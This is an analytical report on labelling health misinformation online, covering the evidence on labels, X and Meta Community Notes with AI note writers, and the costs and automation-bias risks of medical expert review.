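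The effect on sharing was larger. In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, the researchers stamped "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines. Participants would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when none were stamped. With stamps, the figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped headlines but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped false ones. The stamps still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall, but if both effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would have increased it.

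The effect probably shrinks when labels are rare. Suppose a reader thinks that a share *b* of all posts are false, that the system labels a share *s* of those, and that it never labels a true post. Then the reader should expect:

share of unlabelled posts that are false = b(1 − s) ÷ [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)]

A reader who thinks half of all posts are false should expect 20% of unlabelled posts to be false if the system catches 75% of false posts, and 47% if it catches only 10%. In the second case, a missing label is almost no evidence that a post is true. Pennycook and colleagues told participants that 75% of the headlines had been fact-checked, far more than on any real platform. Automatic labelling could bring platforms closer to that level. Readers would then have good reason to trust unlabelled posts more on average, but the false posts that the system missed would also become more credible.

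Other evidence suggests that labels may have a negligible effect on belief in unlabelled content. Clayton and colleagues (2020) found that "disputed" and "rated false" tags did not change how accurate people thought unlabelled headlines were.

Pennycook and colleagues also found a way to remove the effect on sharing. When they stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, people were slightly less willing to share unstamped ones than when there were no stamps. For health posts, this would mean checking and endorsing large numbers of true claims. It would also create a new kind of error, because a "true" stamp on a claim like the one about daily aspirin could harm the patients for whom it is wrong. Telling people that some unlabelled posts are unchecked may not be enough, since the researchers had already told participants this.

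### Whether warnings make people doubt true information

Clayton and colleagues found that general warnings about misleading articles on social media, attached to no particular post, made people less likely to believe true headlines as well as false ones.

In online experiments, 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw a fact-check, tips on spotting misinformation, or news coverage of misinformation, and then rated other claims. In the United States and Poland, most of these messages reduced belief in false claims, but many also reduced belief in true ones. In Hong Kong, the messages had no significant effect on either. For American participants, a fact-check that emphasised who had made the false claim reduced belief in false claims about three times as much as in true ones. A fact-check that focused on the claim itself did not significantly reduce belief in true claims,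 but the difference between the two versions was too small to be sure that the wording mattered.

True posts greatly outnumber false ones on most platforms, so a little extra doubt about each true post could outweigh the benefit, despite the threefold advantage. That would matter less if the doubt soon faded, and in the United States both effects had gone a week later. But participants saw only one message, whereas social media users might see warnings every day, so these experiments cannot show whether repeated warnings make the doubt last. A platform can reduce the risk by labelling specific claims instead of posting general notices that health information online is unreliable.

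### Who the label comes from

In some experiments, though not all, labels attributed to AI persuade people at least as well as labels from other sources. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) showed posts on a range of topics to 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users. The warnings on false posts named an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform as their source. All four types of warning reduced trust in the false posts, AI warnings slightly more than the others. Warnings from other users had no significant effect on willingness to share. AI warnings were clearly the most effective among people with little trust in news organisations, but had no advantage among those with high trust.

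Hegemann similarly found that AI labels reduced Republicans' engagement with false posts more reliably than fact-checkers' labels did. But a 2020 experiment found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false stories. Opinions of AI may have changed since then, and they may vary by product. Renault and colleagues found that participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

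Glauser reports that in research by Martel and colleagues, both Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to ordinary people. But participants considered a jury of ordinary people at least as trustworthy as experts if it was large and politically balanced and its members had consulted one another.

Medical institutions seem to have an advantage in labelling health claims. In 2018, an experiment with 1,198 Americans tested labels on vaccine misinformation. The labels came from algorithms, news media, health institutions, research universities or fact-checking organisations. According to UC Davis, people saw the labels from health institutions and universities as more expert, which indirectly improved their attitudes to vaccines. The experiment took place before the pandemic and before chatbots were common, so opinions of health institutions and AI may be different now. It also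 tested the names of institutions, and a label signed by an individual doctor might work differently.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which people found AI-written health corrections more persuasive in logic and emotion than human-written ones, but less credible as a source. Telling readers that AI had written a message made it less persuasive, whoever had written it. A medical institution's approval could therefore make an AI-drafted label more convincing. It would probably make a wrong label more convincing too, so a platform should use the institution's name only if someone there has checked the label.

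### From belief to behaviour

Readers can still share a post when they believe its label, or act on a claim they doubt. In Horne's experiment, trust in a post was only weakly correlated (0.3) with willingness to share it. Most experiments also ask people what they would share instead of observing what they do share.

Glauser describes two studies that measured actual sharing, though they tested adverts reminding people to think about accuracy, not labels. In the study of 33 million Facebook users, the adverts reduced misinformation sharing by 2.6% among users who had shared misinformation before, in the hour after they saw the adverts. On Twitter, the reduction was up to 6.3%. Both figures are much smaller than the 24.7% in Martel and Rand's surveys. The difference may come from the kind of message as well as the setting, but it is a reason not to assume that survey results will hold on a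 live platform.

There is even less evidence about health behaviour. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* reports that most research on correcting COVID-19 vaccine myths had been inconclusive about whether changing people's beliefs changed their intention to get vaccinated. Intentions cannot be inferred from beliefs, as an earlier trial shows. Nyhan and colleagues (2014) gave some American parents a correction of the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Fewer of them then believed the claim, but the parents with the least favourable views of vaccines also became less likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. These parents may have thought of other objections to defend their position.

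None of these experiments measured whether people later got vaccinated, kept taking a prescribed medicine or saw a doctor. Labels probably affect such decisions for some readers, but nobody yet knows how many. Wrong labels might persuade some patients to ignore good advice, or they might have little effect on what patients do.

### Comparing a wrong label with a missed post

The results from He and colleagues suggest that a wrong label and a missed post do similar damage to one reader's beliefs. A wrong label lowered trust in a true headline by about one point. A correct label lowered trust in a false headline by about 0.8 points, and a reader who sees a missed post doesn't get that correction. The missed post may also gain a little credibility if other posts carry labels. These results support the argument, made in favour of automation, that platforms should count missed posts as real harm.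 An argument that wrong labels are far worse has to rely on other harms, such as harm to the post's author or a gradual loss of trust in correct labels. Both are plausible, but these experiments did not measure them.

The two errors do similar damage per reader, but they may not be equally common. In the earlier example with a precision of 27%, the system published nearly three wrong labels for every correct one. If the labelled posts had similar audiences, the labels would mislead more people than they informed, and readers would be better off without them. With a precision of 95%, the labels would do far more good than harm to people's beliefs, even if the system missed many false posts.

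The medical stakes can matter more than the number of missed posts or wrong labels. Missing a post that tells people with diabetes to replace insulin with cinnamon could lead to a death, while missing one that says vitamin D prevents colds will usually do little harm. A wrong label is most dangerous on a post with urgent and correct advice, such as a list of stroke symptoms that tells readers to call an ambulance. A medical expert could help a platform identify both kinds of high-stakes post in advance, even if software then does most of the labelling.

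When the system cannot reach a verdict, it should usually publish nothing and pass the post to a person if the stakes are high. A public "unverified" label can mislead readers, since uncertain verdicts made people more likely to believe false headlines in one study and less likely to trust some true ones in another.

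## Letting ordinary users approve the notes: results from X and Meta

AI now writes most of the Community Notes that appear on X, and volunteers without medical training vote on which to publish. This is the largest alternative to expert supervision in use, and researchers can study it closely because X publishes the notes, the ratings and its scoring code.

### How X scores a note

Volunteers rate each proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and the software counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply published the notes with the highest averages, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. X therefore estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's own habits and views. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula, which in words is:

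predicted rating = overall baseline + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software gives similar viewpoint numbers to people who tend to rate notes alike. It has no data on their politics, but in practice these numbers follow the divide between left and right. When a rater's number and a note's number have the same sign, their product is positive, and the formula attributes part of a high rating to shared views. The note's score is what remains after the software removes the effects of the raters' generosity and shared viewpoint.

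Suppose a volunteer rates a note about beetroot juice as helpful, which counts as 1. The baseline and the volunteer's generosity together account for 0.3 and a shared viewpoint for another 0.2, which leaves 0.5 towards the note's score. If an equally generous volunteer with the opposite viewpoint gives the same rating, the viewpoint term is −0.2 and 0.9 remains, so approval from the other side adds more to the note's score.

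To appear in public, a note needs a score of at least 0.40, a viewpoint number between −0.5 and 0.5, and a pass on several smaller checks. X also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, as though about nine more people had rated the note and contributed nothing:

note's score = average remainder per rating × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

A note with ten ratings appears only if the remainders average at least 0.76, compared with 0.44 for a note with 100 ratings. The higher threshold makes it harder for a few friends to publish a bad note, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated. Since late 2025, X has used a second scoring model that allows some notes to appear with fewer ratings.

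The formula does not measure whether a note is true. X assumes that people who usually disagree will not both approve a misleading note. That is a sensible defence against political bias, but many medical mistakes have nothing to do with politics. If people on the left and the right share a wrong belief about a drug and approve a note that repeats it, the formula counts their approval towards the note's score.

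### How users rate AI notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) report the first field test of AI fact-checking on a live platform. From November 2025 to January 2026, their software proposed 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts for volunteers to rate. They compared the AI notes with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers.

X supplied the software with posts that users had reported as possibly misleading. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini either wrote a note or abstained. It abstained on 29.0% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and on another 6.9% because it had too little evidence. Of the posts in the second group, 45% later received a note written by a person, and 12% had such a note published. People could therefore sometimes find evidence that the software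 had missed.

X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the rates were similar among notes with at least 30 ratings (27.9% for AI and 27.0% for human notes). The AI started later because X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had reported it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. Where a post had both kinds, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI's. The typical AI note received 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, so the scoring formula penalised the AI notes more heavily.

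Li and Bakker therefore concentrated on individual ratings, which depend less on timing:

| Raters' viewpoint | Average share of "helpful" ratings, AI notes | Average share of "helpful" ratings, human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI notes' advantage was smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of these comparisons, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

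The AI's advantage looked larger on health and medicine than on any other topic. Among centrist raters it was 0.170 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.104 across all topics. But Li and Bakker treat the results by topic as exploratory. When they kept only the posts that had both kinds of note, the health advantage fell to 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.26. The AI may therefore have no greater advantage on health than on other topics, or no advantage on health at all. Li and Bakker suggest that AI does well on health because authoritative sources are plentiful. That is plausible for old vaccine myths, but less so for the unsettled claims that cause labelling systems the most trouble.

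Volunteers could also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%). When their ratings were less than fully favourable, they ticked "not needed" in 36.6% of ratings on AI notes and 25.7% of those on human notes. They often ticked it when the AI had taken a joke or a personal opinion literally. Ordinary users may be well suited to catching that mistake, since doing so requires no medical training.

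*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street, covers seven months of data up to March 2026 and gives a more favourable picture of AI. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X published 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes with enough ratings for a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were judged "helpful".

The two studies reach different conclusions about who gets more notes published mainly because they make different comparisons. R Street compared AI notes with every human note on X, including notes on posts that hardly anyone saw and many warnings about cryptocurrency scams. AI writers receive posts that users have already asked about, and these attract more raters. Li and Bakker's comparison is the fairer test of writing quality because it compares notes on the same posts, but it covers only one AI writer. AI writers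 vary widely. In R Street's data, the verdict was favourable for more than 86% of the notes from each of the seven most productive accounts, but for only 31.6% of the notes from the weakest.

R Street also calculated that AI writers needed 304 ratings for every published note, compared with 908 for human writers. The difference matters because most notes never get enough ratings. Even so, volunteers marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which R Street estimates took about 6,900 hours.

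### X's own AI writers

The eight accounts that, by Indicator's count, wrote half of all visible notes in May 2026 were anonymous. That October, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing*, a joint article with Indicator's editors, that X ran the accounts behind most of the published notes. In September, six of X's accounts had written more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all the notes that volunteers rated helpful. Community Notes began as a way to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, but X now writes most of the notes that users vote to approve.

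Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the software behind these accounts, which they develop at X's parent company. It works in four steps:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a published note, and the software drops most of the rest.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. Engineers trained one of them on what volunteers had previously found helpful.
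3. Filters reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, resemble notes that volunteers recently rejected, or cite a source that does not match the image in the post.
4. After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute. It can delete a note that seems bound to fail after as few as three ratings.

In June 2026 the software produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted roughly 40,000 of them, and volunteers rated about 3,600 helpful. The filters save volunteers a great deal of time. X's accounts wrote 41% of proposed notes that month and 52% of published ones, but their notes received only 22% of all ratings. The number of notes published each day, whether written by people or AI, rose by 86% in the year after X admitted its first AI writer. A health post now has a better chance of getting a note than if volunteers had to write them all.

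Training the software to win volunteers' approval is a problem for medical notes. Miller and colleagues measure its success by helpful ratings, views, speed and the number of ratings used, and they report no check of whether its notes are accurate. On most posts, the note that volunteers prefer is probably also accurate. When it isn't, the training still favours that note. If volunteers reject a correct but unwelcome note about a popular supplement, the filter that looks for similar notes could then stop the software from submitting other correct ones.

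Because all six accounts use Grok, they are also more likely to repeat the same errors. Notes from other writers offer some protection because volunteers can compare them. But 42% of posts with a published note in June had only AI notes, so volunteers had no human-written note for comparison.

### Whether "helpful" means medically correct

The best evidence comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Allen and colleagues, in which medical professionals rated the accuracy of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that they found 98% of the notes accurate. Miller and colleagues put the share that was entirely accurate at 97%. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be from about 94% to 99%. This is a strong result for a system without medical reviewers, and it undermines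 any claim that ordinary users cannot produce reliable health corrections.

But people wrote those notes in 2022 and 2023, before X allowed AI note writers, and on a subject that fact-checkers and health agencies had already covered heavily. A volunteer correcting a vaccine rumour in 2023 could usually find a published rebuttal, but someone correcting a new claim about a peptide injection might not. The notes' high accuracy also does not prove that the voting removed errors, since the writers may have made few to begin with.

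No published study appears to have had medical experts check AI-written health notes in the same way. The nearest substitute is the "incorrect" box that Li and Bakker's volunteers could tick when they did not find a note fully helpful. They ticked it in 24.0% of such ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence that readers do not see AI notes as less accurate, but the volunteers were ordinary users, whose ability to judge medical accuracy still needs testing.

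An audit would have to measure how often volunteers approve wrong notes as well as how often they approve right ones:

share of published notes that are wrong = (w × a) ÷ [w × a + (1 − w) × b]

Here *w* is the share of proposed notes that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrong notes that volunteers approve, and *b* is the share of right notes that they approve. Suppose 5% of the AI's proposed health notes are wrong and volunteers approve 9% of the right ones. If they approve only 2% of the wrong ones, about 1% of published notes will be wrong. If they cannot tell the difference and approve 9% of both, 5% of published notes will be wrong. If the wrong notes are more persuasive and volunteers approve 15% of them, the figure rises to 8%, which makes the published notes less accurate than the proposed ones. Since X's data are public, researchers could estimate all three numbers by having doctors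 judge a random sample of approved and rejected notes.

Volunteers do catch some errors. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that dated an incident to September 2025 and said this was after Donald Trump's presidency had ended. Volunteers voted it down. Anyone who follows the news could spot that mistake, but few people could tell that a note had mistaken missing evidence for evidence of safety, especially if the note linked to a real trial.

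A wrong note can also do harm even if volunteers never approve it. In October 2025, the television channel MSNBC posted a video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI account proposed a note stating that the footage was from 2017. The video was new, and volunteers never approved the note. But contributors can see drafts, and screenshots of this one spread across X. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the claim and later deleted it, and other users accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI account eventually acknowledged the error. A draft that wrongly called a doctor's advice false could spread in the same way, and a screenshot would not show that volunteers had rejected it.

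### When a correct note fails

The need for agreement can also keep accurate notes from appearing. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state governor and law enforcement disputed the claims. People and AI accounts submitted notes, but volunteers approved none of them. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that before the US midterm elections in November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X had no visible note.

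These were election claims, and a bogus cancer cure should divide people less, though vaccines may be an exception. Since the CDC changed its autism page in November 2025, a note that cites paediatricians on vaccines and autism contradicts a federal agency, and volunteers may disagree about which to trust. A medical panel could approve that note on the evidence alone, but under X's formula it would not appear until enough people who normally disagree had accepted it.

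AI writers can also have trouble finding the evidence. DiResta, who studies online rumours, built an AI writer for election claims and approves each of its notes before submission. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, and officials may answer a rumour only on Facebook or X, where the software may not be able to read the reply. It then has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. An AI writer checking a rumour about a contaminated medicine might also have to wait if the local health department's website blocked it.

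AI note writers rely on professional fact-checks, much as volunteers do. R Street found that they frequently cite Reuters, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. When those organisations have interviewed doctors for a fact-check, the doctors have indirectly shaped the note but have not approved it.

### How many notes appear, and how late

X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, and they appear on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. R Street reports about six hours, but it counts from when someone writes the note and excludes notes that never received a verdict. LatamChequea's average of 14 days is hard to reconcile with either figure. X locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, so an average that long would mean that many notes were written well after the post or decided just before the lock.

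The main cause of delay is a shortage of ratings. In October 2026, 88% of all notes were waiting for more ratings, a share that DiResta and Indicator describe as fairly stable over three years. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 waiting notes that met all of X's main conditions except the minimum score. A third of these notes had ratings that were good enough for publication, but too few of them. Many notes in this group will never get enough ratings. Among the older ones, 44% received no further ratings from established volunteers after the first day.

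Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% and roughly doubled the odds that a post's author would delete it. Both studies measured what people did, unlike most experiments on labels.

But a late note has little left to prevent. Laprevotte cites research in which notes became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened. If a note then cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, it prevents about 9% of the total:

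0.20 × 0.46 ≈ 0.09

With a 62% cut, the figure is about 12%. Most false posts never get a note. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that 20.5% of the X posts fact-checked by the American bureau of the news agency AFP carry one. At that rate, notes would prevent only about 2% of engagement across all those posts. The estimate is rough because its inputs come from different posts and periods, and AI writers have since made notes quicker to write. Still, it shows how notes can have a strong effect on the posts that get them but a small effect on misinformation overall.

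Writing notes faster has limited benefit because they must still wait for the vote. X's software proposes the first lasting note on 60% of the posts where it competes with another writer. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as its ratings match or exceed those of five previously published notes on eight measures. In a simulation on 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not. Notes that both systems published typically appeared 0.9 hours sooner under the rule. Randomly selected raters liked the extra notes about as much as those that only X's system published, though less than X's published notes overall.

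The rule would also change how easily people could manipulate the vote. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's system, but only 5.6% with the new rule added. However, the rule raised the share of chosen notes that five coordinated accounts could push through from 4.0% to 17.7%. A supplement company has a motive to block notes on its adverts or promote notes against its critics, and a public vote lets it try. Outsiders would find it much harder to flood a closed medical panel with votes.

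### Meta's notes

Meta's system is harder to assess because the company keeps its version of the algorithm closed. According to Laprevotte, it publishes only 6% of proposed notes, a lower rate than X's. Meta reports that it has 1.4 million contributors in the United States and that more than 200 million people saw a note in July 2026. Mündges points out that seeing a note may not mean much, because Meta prints notes in a smaller font and partly hides them behind a "more" link, and readers have to open a separate window to reach the sources. People in other countries also do not see notes approved by American users, even on the same post.

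Notes rarely appear on claims that professionals have already debunked. Mantzarlis found notes on just 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. The posts without notes included a false claim about a children's vaccine and another about the health benefits of nicotine pouches. A fact-checker had already done the medical research for both, but neither post had a published note to show viewers the findings.

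Meta told Indicator that it now labels twice as many American posts per day as the fact-checking programme did, and that its notes need time to become established. Both figures can be right if volunteers choose different posts from professionals. Mantzarlis (2026) similarly found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that volunteers behave differently from professionals and do not always use notes to check facts. A large number of labelled posts is therefore weak evidence that notes are correcting health misinformation. Meta would need to publish how many dangerous medical claims receive a correct note, and how quickly.

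### Drafts that users help to revise

Volunteers can't correct a nearly right note by voting on it. In February 2026 X introduced *collaborative notes*, in which Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. This could suit medicine well, because a nurse or pharmacist who noticed a missing warning could suggest adding it.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May 2026, on 10,600 posts. Volunteers rated the final versions as more helpful than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Notes improved most when volunteers challenged the draft's main claim, questioned whether the note was needed, or asked for changes to its wording. But almost half of all suggestions contained nothing that anyone could verify. Grok accepted 38% of the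 criticisms of sources but only 1% of the suggestions that expressed a personal value judgement.

X published only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. Part of the reason may be that the posts were harder to correct or less widely seen, since 76.5% of them had attracted no other kind of note. The bigger problem was a lack of ratings. A typical collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while a typical human-written note had 23. Each revision also needs new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version rated the second. A pharmacist's correction could improve a note and still leave it unpublished, because X gives the pharmacist one vote, like anyone else.

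## Setting up review by medical experts

Under expert supervision, a pharmacist who spots a dangerous mistake can change the label or stop it. A platform can give medical experts this power in four ways. They can approve every label before it appears, approve the label for each claim once and let software apply it to copies, check a random sample of labels, or decide appeals from people who think a label is wrong.

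### What each kind of review costs and catches

In the earlier example with 95% specificity, the system picks out 67,000 posts a day. Suppose an expert has to approve each label and spends three minutes on it:

67,000 posts × 3 minutes = 201,000 minutes = 3,350 hours

A doctor who spends six hours a day reviewing gets through 120 posts, so the platform would need about 560 doctors on duty every day of the year to approve every label, which is unrealistic.

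The total depends heavily on the three-minute estimate, which is only a guess. In *Improving medical experts' efficiency of misinformation detection* (Nabożny, Balcerzak and colleagues, 2022), nine doctors took an average of 18 to 35 seconds, depending on the specialty, to judge single sentences from health websites. At 30 seconds a post, the daily load would fall to about 560 hours. At the 20 minutes per claim that Joseph and colleagues' experts needed, it would exceed 22,000 hours. Someone approving a public label has to read the post, the draft and at least the main source, so three minutes is probably too short for an unfamiliar claim.

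The table compares the four kinds of review at three minutes per decision. It uses three illustrative assumptions: the 67,000 posts contain 8,000 different claims, experts sample 300 labels a day, and authors appeal against 2% of labels.

| What experts review | Hours per day | Delay before the label appears | Errors they can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label | 3,350 | Until an expert reaches the post | Any wrong label, before readers see it |
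| Each claim once | 400 | Only until an expert approves the claim | Wrong verdicts, but not posts that software matches to the wrong claim |
| A random sample | 15 | None | Mainly errors that the software often repeats |
| Appeals | 67 | None, but a wrong label may stay up until the decision | Wrong labels whose authors object |

A sample of 300 labels covers fewer than one in 200, so experts will never see most mistakes. They can still estimate the error rate, and when they find a wrong verdict, software can withdraw it from every matching post. Sampling is also the only one of the four methods that can reveal misinformation the system failed to label, but only if experts also sample unlabelled posts.

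Appeals are a poor guide to the overall error rate because the people who appeal are not typical. A company selling supplements loses money when a label appears on its video, whereas a patient in a support forum may delete the post instead of appealing.

The four kinds of review work best together. If experts approved each claim once, sampled the labels and decided appeals, they would work about 480 hours a day in total. That would take 80 doctors, which is still a lot for one platform but far fewer than 560.

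### Shortening the queue

Grouping saves the most time when a few claims account for most of the posts. The 8,000 claims in the table could consist of 1,000 common ones, which appear in 60,000 posts, and 7,000 that appear only once. If experts had already judged 900 of the common claims, they would have 7,100 left, which would take 355 hours. That is only slightly less than before, because nearly all the remaining claims appear only once.

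Because an expert approves each claim only once and software copies the verdict to an average of 60 posts, a single mistake can mislabel many posts. The expert should therefore see several versions of the claim and record which ones the verdict covers. For example, the software should not copy a verdict on "cinnamon replaces insulin" to "my doctor says cinnamon does not replace insulin", even though the two use almost the same words.

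Platforms can rank the claims that appear only once by harm. A platform can estimate how many people will see a post and how badly someone could be hurt by following its advice, then send the most dangerous posts to experts first. If 10% of the 7,100 claims could cause serious harm, reviewing them for three minutes each would take about 36 hours a day, or the work of six doctors. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 40 doctors. The other 6,390 claims would have to wait, go to fact-checkers or stay unlabelled, unless the platform let software decide them.

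Better software would also leave experts fewer posts to check. With 99.9% specificity, the system would flag only 18,980 posts, all of which experts could check in about 950 hours, even without grouping.

### A filter that doubled what doctors found

Nabożny and colleagues tried to save time another way, by removing text that doctors did not need to read. They collected 247 online articles on disputed medical subjects and split them into more than 10,000 sentences. Nine doctors (two cardiologists, a gynaecologist, three psychiatrists and three paediatricians) each judged about 1,000 sentences within their own specialty and could consult medical databases.

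The doctors marked a sentence as non-credible if it was false, unverifiable, outdated or likely to persuade patients to go against medical recommendations. This definition covers some true statements, which a system that checked only facts would miss. For example, one sentence said that statins, which lower cholesterol, deplete the body's coenzyme Q10. Nabożny and colleagues accept that this is true, but explain that doctors would object to it because it could discourage patients from taking a drug whose benefits far outweigh that risk.

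More than a quarter of the non-credible sentences made sense only with a neighbouring sentence, so the researchers grouped the text into passages of three sentences. They then trained a separate program for each of ten topics to recognise passages with nothing non-credible in them. If a program's confidence score for a passage was high enough, the passage was removed from the doctors' queue.

| Topic | Non-credible passages before filtering | After filtering | Gain |
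|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for children | 19.5% | 66.9% | 3.4 times |
| Allergy testing | 18.4% | 59.2% | 3.2 times |
| Steroids for children | 12.4% | 34.8% | 2.8 times |
| Cholesterol and statins | 20.2% | 54.1% | 2.7 times |
| Caesarean or natural birth | 16.4% | 37.6% | 2.3 times |
| Antioxidants | 18.7% | 35.9% | 1.9 times |
| Heart supplements | 44.7% | 64.9% | 1.5 times |
| Vaccination | 41.3% | 63.5% | 1.5 times |
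| Diet and autism | 46.7% | 69.1% | 1.5 times |
| Psychiatry | 37.7% | 49.1% | 1.3 times |

On average, doctors working through the filtered queue would find 2.2 times as many non-credible passages in the same time. The researchers calculated this from judgements the doctors had already made. They did not test the filter with doctors using it. The gains were smaller on topics where non-credible passages were already common, partly because there was less room for improvement.

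The filter also hid some misinformation. Depending on the topic, between 1.4% and 16.5% of the passages it removed were not harmless. On heart supplements, 13.6% of the removed passages contained something non-credible. Nabożny and colleagues argue that doctors could never read everything anyway. That is fair if the unfiltered queue is too long to finish, but a filter may hide the same kind of claim every time, whereas choosing passages at random gives every false claim some chance of reaching a doctor.

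The programs relied largely on vocabulary and style. For antibiotics, words such as "garlic" and "colloidal silver" counted against a passage, while complex sentences and cautious words such as "perhaps" counted in its favour. A seller who wrote in a careful, medical style might get past the filter. Current language models would probably do better than these programs from 2022, but a platform would have to measure what they filter out. Doubling the share of false claims in the posts doctors review would also be far from enough on unsorted posts. If 2% of posts contained a false claim, doubling that share to 4% would still leave doctors spending more than 95% of their time on posts without one.

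### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection to human review is that experts may approve whatever the software suggests, which would make saving their time pointless. Recent trials with doctors give this objection some support.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all doctors registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors received its normal recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's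 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received the normal advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with normal advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the other half were unaffected, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

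Citations may make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

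In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the cases with convincing sources may also have been harder. But a draft label nearly always comes with a source, and a trial that tested the right drug in the wrong patients could easily seem to support the label.

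Other studies found doctors more resistant to AI influence. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care doctors on photographs of skin conditions and found that wrong AI suggestions hardly changed their accuracy. However, without AI, these doctors' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received an AI's assessment from those of doctors who had not, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the AI.

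A very low rate of harm can also mean that the AI was seldom wrong. In a trial from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer, to the detriment of their diagnosis, in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those readings, so about one in ten of its errors did harm. The same rate would matter much more for the 67,000 posts, because the software is wrong about 49,000 of them:

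wrong labels after review = wrong drafts × share that reviewers accept

If reviewers accepted one in ten of the wrong drafts and all the correct ones, 4,900 wrong labels would appear each day and precision would rise from 27% to 79%. If they accepted 35% of the wrong drafts, which is about how often the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study abandoned a correct answer when the AI was wrong, precision would reach only 51%. Even reviewers this biased would improve the system a great deal, but nearly half of its labels would still be wrong.

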